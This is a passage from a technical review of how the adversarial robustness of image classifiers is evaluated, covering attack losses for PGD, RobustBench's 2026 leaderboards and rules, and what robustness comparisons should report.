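An attack can also exaggerate the gap between two defences without changing their order. Hypersphere embedding leads TRADES by 6.22 points under cross-entropy but by only 0.63 under MIFPE, so about nine tenths of its apparent advantage came from the cross-entropy attack. Except for neural level sets and hypersphere embedding, the cross-entropy figures were too high by more even amounts, between 1.22 and 5.31 points above the lowest known accuracies, which is why most of the order survived.

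For the same reason, a fairly loose upper bound can still rank models correctly. MIFPE puts all 19 models in the same order as the lowest known accuracies. So does the Carlini-Wagner loss, although its figures are up to 2.82 points too high. DLR gets the order wrong for only two pairs of models, whose accuracies are close.

MIFPE was less reliable on MNIST. It gave an adversarial accuracy of 94.88 percent for a network trained with MMA, a method that enlarges the distance between images and the decision boundary, and 93.67 percent for one trained with TRADES. The lowest known accuracies reverse the order, at 91.40 percent for MMA and 92.71 percent for TRADES. Correcting the loss evidently did not make 100 iterations of PGD strong enough to rank these two networks correctly.

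### RobustBench in 2026

Evaluators who choose their own attacks can easily produce figures that are not comparable. To avoid this, Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench around one standard evaluation. The maintainers test every model on a given leaderboard with the same perturbation budget, and they run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the accuracy in the original paper. A submission needs a public paper and access to the trained model. The maintainers can temporarily list a model they cannot access, but they mark its result as unverified.

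The rules exclude models that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack works reliably on such models, so including them would mainly reward defences that make attacks fail. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack, its gradient-free component, lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks did. Other researchers can submit stronger attacks, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy found by any listed evaluation.

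On 2 April 2026, the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 99 entries, up from 63 in 2021. An adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 ranked first, with 73.71 percent adversarial accuracy and 93.68 percent clean accuracy. No entry came from a paper published in 2025 or 2026, so the list may not represent the newest defences.

The column for stronger attacks changed the conclusion about four models that add a component to a network already on a leaderboard. Three of them use MeanSparse, which simplifies the network's internal features after training. The fourth adds a neural ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation. One result in the table is from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard as it stood a day later.

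| Added component and base network | Base network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

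Under AutoAttack, adding MeanSparse or the neural ODE seemed to improve the base network's adversarial accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Under stronger attacks, each network did worse with the added component than without it. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA, which replaces misleading gradients in the backward pass. For the neural ODE, the evaluators also used perturbations computed on the base network. The components probably interfered with AutoAttack's gradients more than they helped the classifier.

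The leaderboard does not always list the lowest published accuracy for a defence. It lists 40.22 percent for neural level sets, but Yu and Xu's single PGD run with MIFPE had already reached 40.06 percent in 2023. It also lists the possible unreliability of the evaluation as unknown for 32 of its 99 entries.

Almost all comparisons on the leaderboard are between upper bounds, so they don't prove which model is more robust. The exceptions involve a small convolutional network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent and an accuracy of 32.64 percent under AutoAttack. Its proven figure is higher than the adversarial accuracy of the seven models ranked below it, so it must be more robust than they are at this budget. One of the seven is a WideResNet-28-10 from bilateral adversarial training, which has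 an accuracy of 29.35 percent under attack and more than twice the small network's clean accuracy.

### Comparisons that still rest on plain PGD

RobustBench does not cover the comparisons in which Lee and Chandrakasan found the largest errors. It is meant to track defences, and its CIFAR-10 list labels only one entry as a conventionally trained model. Researchers who compare widths, pruning methods or regularisation without adversarial training have to choose their own attack, and many choose PGD.

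*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists the attacks used for each published result on pruning. A 2022 study compared four kinds of pruning on four convolutional architectures and three datasets, using only PGD in $L_\infty$. A 2020 study of dynamic pruning used PGD, FGSM and an attack called WRM.

These studies compared their pruned networks with adversarially trained ones, which makes a very large error less likely. In Lee and Chandrakasan's comparisons of training methods, the corrections changed PGD accuracy for adversarially trained networks by less than 1.5 points. But if two pruning methods differ by only a point, an error of that size could still change which seems better. Studies of pruning without adversarial training are rare, according to the review, but the corrections matter more for them because overestimation on the dense network alone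 can create an apparent loss of 25 points.

### What a comparison has to report

A reader can judge a difference between two networks only if the evaluator describes the attack used on each. The loss is the first setting to report because it can matter more than the others. In one of Yu and Xu's tests, on a network whose results match TRADES, replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE in ordinary PGD lowered accuracy by 2.04 points. Adding momentum and a decreasing step size lowered it by only 0.20 to 0.29 points, depending on the loss.

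A comparison between two networks can be unfair even when both are attacked with the same loss. TRADES leads YOPO by 9.16 points under cross-entropy, 6.92 under the Carlini-Wagner loss and 6.56 under DLR, but by 8.25 when each network is scored by its lowest known accuracy. Running several losses on each network as a cascade makes an unfair comparison less likely. The evaluator should then state every loss and any rescaling of the logits or change of label.

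The number of steps needs to be reported with the step size, the schedule by which that size changes, the total number of back-propagations, and the number of restarts. Lee and Chandrakasan report the accuracy of the unregularised WideResNet-28 under plain PGD at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 as 22.58 percent in one table and 21.47 percent in another. A different number of random starts would explain the discrepancy, but the first table does not include that number.

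Testing at a single budget can also miss an error that testing at several would reveal. Under plain PGD, the network with the input-gradient penalty is 22.12 points ahead of the unregularised one at an $L_2$ budget of 0.3, 1.92 points behind at 0.5, and 13.30 points behind at 1.0. Two networks' robust accuracies can cross as the budget grows without any measurement error, but a reversal this sharp is a reason to repeat the test with a better attack. After correction, the penalised network leads at all three budgets.

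For small differences, the evaluator should also publish which images survived. Suppose that $b$ of $N$ test images survive only on network A and $c$ survive only on network B. The difference in adversarial accuracy is $(b - c)/N$, and its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{N}$$

If two networks disagree on 500 of 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.22 points, so a lead of 0.2 points is well within chance but a lead of 2 points is not. This standard error accounts only for the choice of test images, not for overestimation or variation between training runs.

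Finally, the evaluator should plot accuracy against iterations for each network, on the same axes and with the same loss. If the curves cross or one is still falling at the end, the ranking depends on when the attack stopped, and the evaluator should extend both runs. Even a flat curve can overstate accuracy. In another of Yu and Xu's tests, which appears to be of the neural level sets defence although the caption names TRADES, accuracy under cross-entropy was 79.83 percent after one step and 79.79 percent after 100. With MIFPE it fell from 49.76 to 40.06 percent.
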